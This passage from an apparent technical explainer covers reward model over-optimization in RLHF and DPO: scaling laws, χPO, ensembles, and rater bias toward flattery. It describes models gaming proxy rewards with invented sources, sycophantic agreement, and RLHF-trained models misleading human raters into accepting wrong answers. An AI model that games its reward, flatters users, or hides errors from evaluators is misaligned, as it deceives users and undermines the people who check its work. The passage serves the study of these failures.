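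| n | Chance of keeping an invented source | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.10 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.63 | −0.53 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 3.00 | −2.00 |

The reward model is right about 999 responses in 1,000, and when it chooses among ten samples, its rare mistake hardly matters. True quality peaks at about 1.8 with 38 samples, and with 1,000 it is lower than it would be without the reward model. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. RLOO can also raise the score while lowering true quality, because a sample with invented sources scores above the rest of its group and the update makes such responses more common.

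Ordinary noise in the scores would do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions with the same variance, true quality rises half as fast as the score but never falls. They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may still favor length where extra words no longer help.

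### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao's team needed far more judgements than people could affordably give, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train and validate smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then raised the proxy's score by best-of-n sampling or PPO and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

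- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and
- d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

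Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests, because the gold score at any given divergence was about the same with or without it. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

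DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of the KL coefficient. Win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Runs with a weak penalty did best after training on a quarter of the data. The 6.9B model over-optimized less than the 1B model, and IPO less than the other two losses. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimization.

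Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the problem described earlier, that these losses don't control the probabilities of responses outside the data. Zhang and colleagues also found that DPO's implicit rewards were less accurate than separate preference models on newly generated responses.

A fall in quality isn't always caused by errors in the reward. Tang and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall in both online and offline training, but the collapse in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* went away when the team added a small constant to every reward.

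### What more data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much further optimization can go with more comparisons. They used a 70B reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true gain from each proxy, using up to 8,192 samples per prompt, grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

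Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain of

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further movement from the reference can't raise the limit, but it still gives the policy more chances to exploit errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful KL budget and raises the limit by about 40%.

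The exact curve is uncertain. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, though √M fitted much worse. The theory also assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated and that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards, so it doesn't cover methods that choose comparisons as they learn. Aouad and colleagues name these methods as a next step.

Recent work also finds over-optimization with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, or lists of criteria for marking an answer. In its medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), GRPO made a legal-reasoning model's answers 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The model's answers went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 held-out examples and from wrong to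 right on only 4.

### When to be optimistic and when to be pessimistic

The exploration bonuses described earlier treat uncertain responses as better than the data suggest, while research on offline reinforcement learning recommends treating them as worse. Both rules are sound, but they suit different situations.

Suppose a model will answer the same prompt 100 times. Response A is worth 1 per use, and response D is equally likely to be worth 3 on every use or −3 on every use. If a rater judges D after its first use, the model can try D and keep it only if it is good. Half the time it gains 300 in total, and half the time it loses 3 once and then returns to A for a total of 96. The average is 198, compared with 100 for always using A. If no rater will ever judge D, the model must commit to one response, and D earns 0 on average while A still earns 100. Trying D is better in the first case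 because the model can correct a mistake, even though its beliefs about D are the same in both.

A learner should therefore value D optimistically, at 3, when fresh feedback will follow, and pessimistically, at −3, when it won't. VPO applies both rules by reversing the sign of its bonus for offline training. RLOO with a frozen reward model calls for pessimism even though it samples on-policy, because it collects no new labels. A bonus for uncertain responses would push it towards those that the reward model scores least reliably. A developer can also combine the rules by using optimism to choose which responses raters see and pessimism to choose which ones training reinforces.

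### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that over-optimization in offline training comes partly from the algorithm and not only from gaps in the data. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. If z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), DPO uses log z and χPO uses

z + log z.

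It also clips the resulting gap between winner and loser. The change is equivalent to adding a second penalty to the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence:

½·(E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1).

This divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes rare responses more likely. The policy in an earlier example made one response 10^38 times as likely with a KL divergence of only 0.87. For that policy, the average ratio in the formula above is about 10^36. Huang and colleagues prove that this average ratio limits how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference's responses carries over to another policy's, so the penalty is large where the scores are least reliable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as the reference does, while using both penalties lowers that limit to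 11 times.

They illustrate the difference with a prompt that has a safe response, worth 0.5, which the reference model produces half the time. Two other responses have a probability of 0.05% each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and every other response is worth 0. If the comparisons include neither rare response, the learner may mistake the worthless one for the good one. The table shows the resulting policies when β is 0.05.

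| Policy | Safe response | Overrated response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL penalty only, as in DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

Raising β to 0.15 would bring the safe response to 94% under the KL penalty alone. But a larger β also keeps the policy from using correct rewards, and Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no β works well for DPO.

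χPO's guarantee also needs less from the data. To come within ε of a chosen policy, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε², where C is that policy's average ratio to the reference. The data have to cover only the policy that the developer hopes to match, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose. The guarantee still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and no method can offer one of this kind for preferences that no set of scores can represent. Offline VPO's extra term doesn't achieve it either, unless the set of policies meets a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy.

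In the experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o determined the win rates.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual β of 0.05 and one pass, the difference was not significant. χPO's advantage is that it still works with too many passes or too weak a penalty. However, it reduces the chance of finding an excellent but rare response, because the penalty applies equally to the good and bad rare responses in the example.

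### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

Another pessimistic method trains several reward models and lowers the reward for a response when their scores for it differ. The reward might be the lowest score in the ensemble, or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Under the lowest-score rule, the three-model ensemble in the first section would give 2.9 to the response with similar scores and −1 to the one with differing scores.

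But suppose all three score a response with invented sources at about 4. Because they agree, the response receives no penalty. This can easily happen, since the members usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the members' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on n of them approaches the best achievable true reward at a rate of 1/√n. If they share a bias, adding members brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased reward.

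In experiments, using several reward models or evaluators has not fully prevented reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data to test ensembles of reward models, some with members that differed in pretraining and others with members that differed only in fine-tuning. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several specific hacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on judgements of its solutions to school mathematics problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising, because the model had found ways to score well with all the evaluators at once.

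### Errors that new labels correct, and errors they repeat

Fresh feedback can deal with invented sources. Once the policy starts to produce them, a rater who checks the sources will reject these responses, and the next reward model will score them lower. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their fitted curve. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

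β·d·log k.

Two rounds add 0.69·β·d, and gaining that much again takes four rounds, then eight. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

In Gao's experiments, however, the gold model was right by definition. Human raters can be wrong, and a better reward model learns their errors more accurately. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time, and the reference policy writes each equally often. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β = 0.1, the best policy for that reward gives the flattering answer 98% of the time. Collecting more labels from these raters would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not remove the gap.

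Length bias is a familiar error in reward models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer longer responses and that reward models can learn this preference, which is why many benchmarks now correct for length.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that raters' bias toward flattery can survive even with unlimited labels. The reward favors agreement only if the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction is positive, so a majority for agreement is not enough. If agreement wins 60% of the time on nine kinds of pair but only 1% on a tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favors correction.

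Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they compared 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, but this needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy could learn to exploit.

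Raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how much the preferred and rejected responses in three human datasets validated the user. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

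| Type of claim | Anthropic's dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate because the user was right. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Who gives the labels and what they are asked to judge may therefore matter more than the number of labels.

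Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading rubrics around values they had selected as likely to reward flattery, such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps of GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, rubrics that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than rubrics that suppressed them. Checking that raters agree with one another doesn't solve the problem either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias and so agree on the wrong answer.

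Training can also make errors harder for raters to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. New labels from these raters would have rewarded some of the errors that training had made more convincing. More time, or tools for checking answers, might have helped them catch more of these errors.
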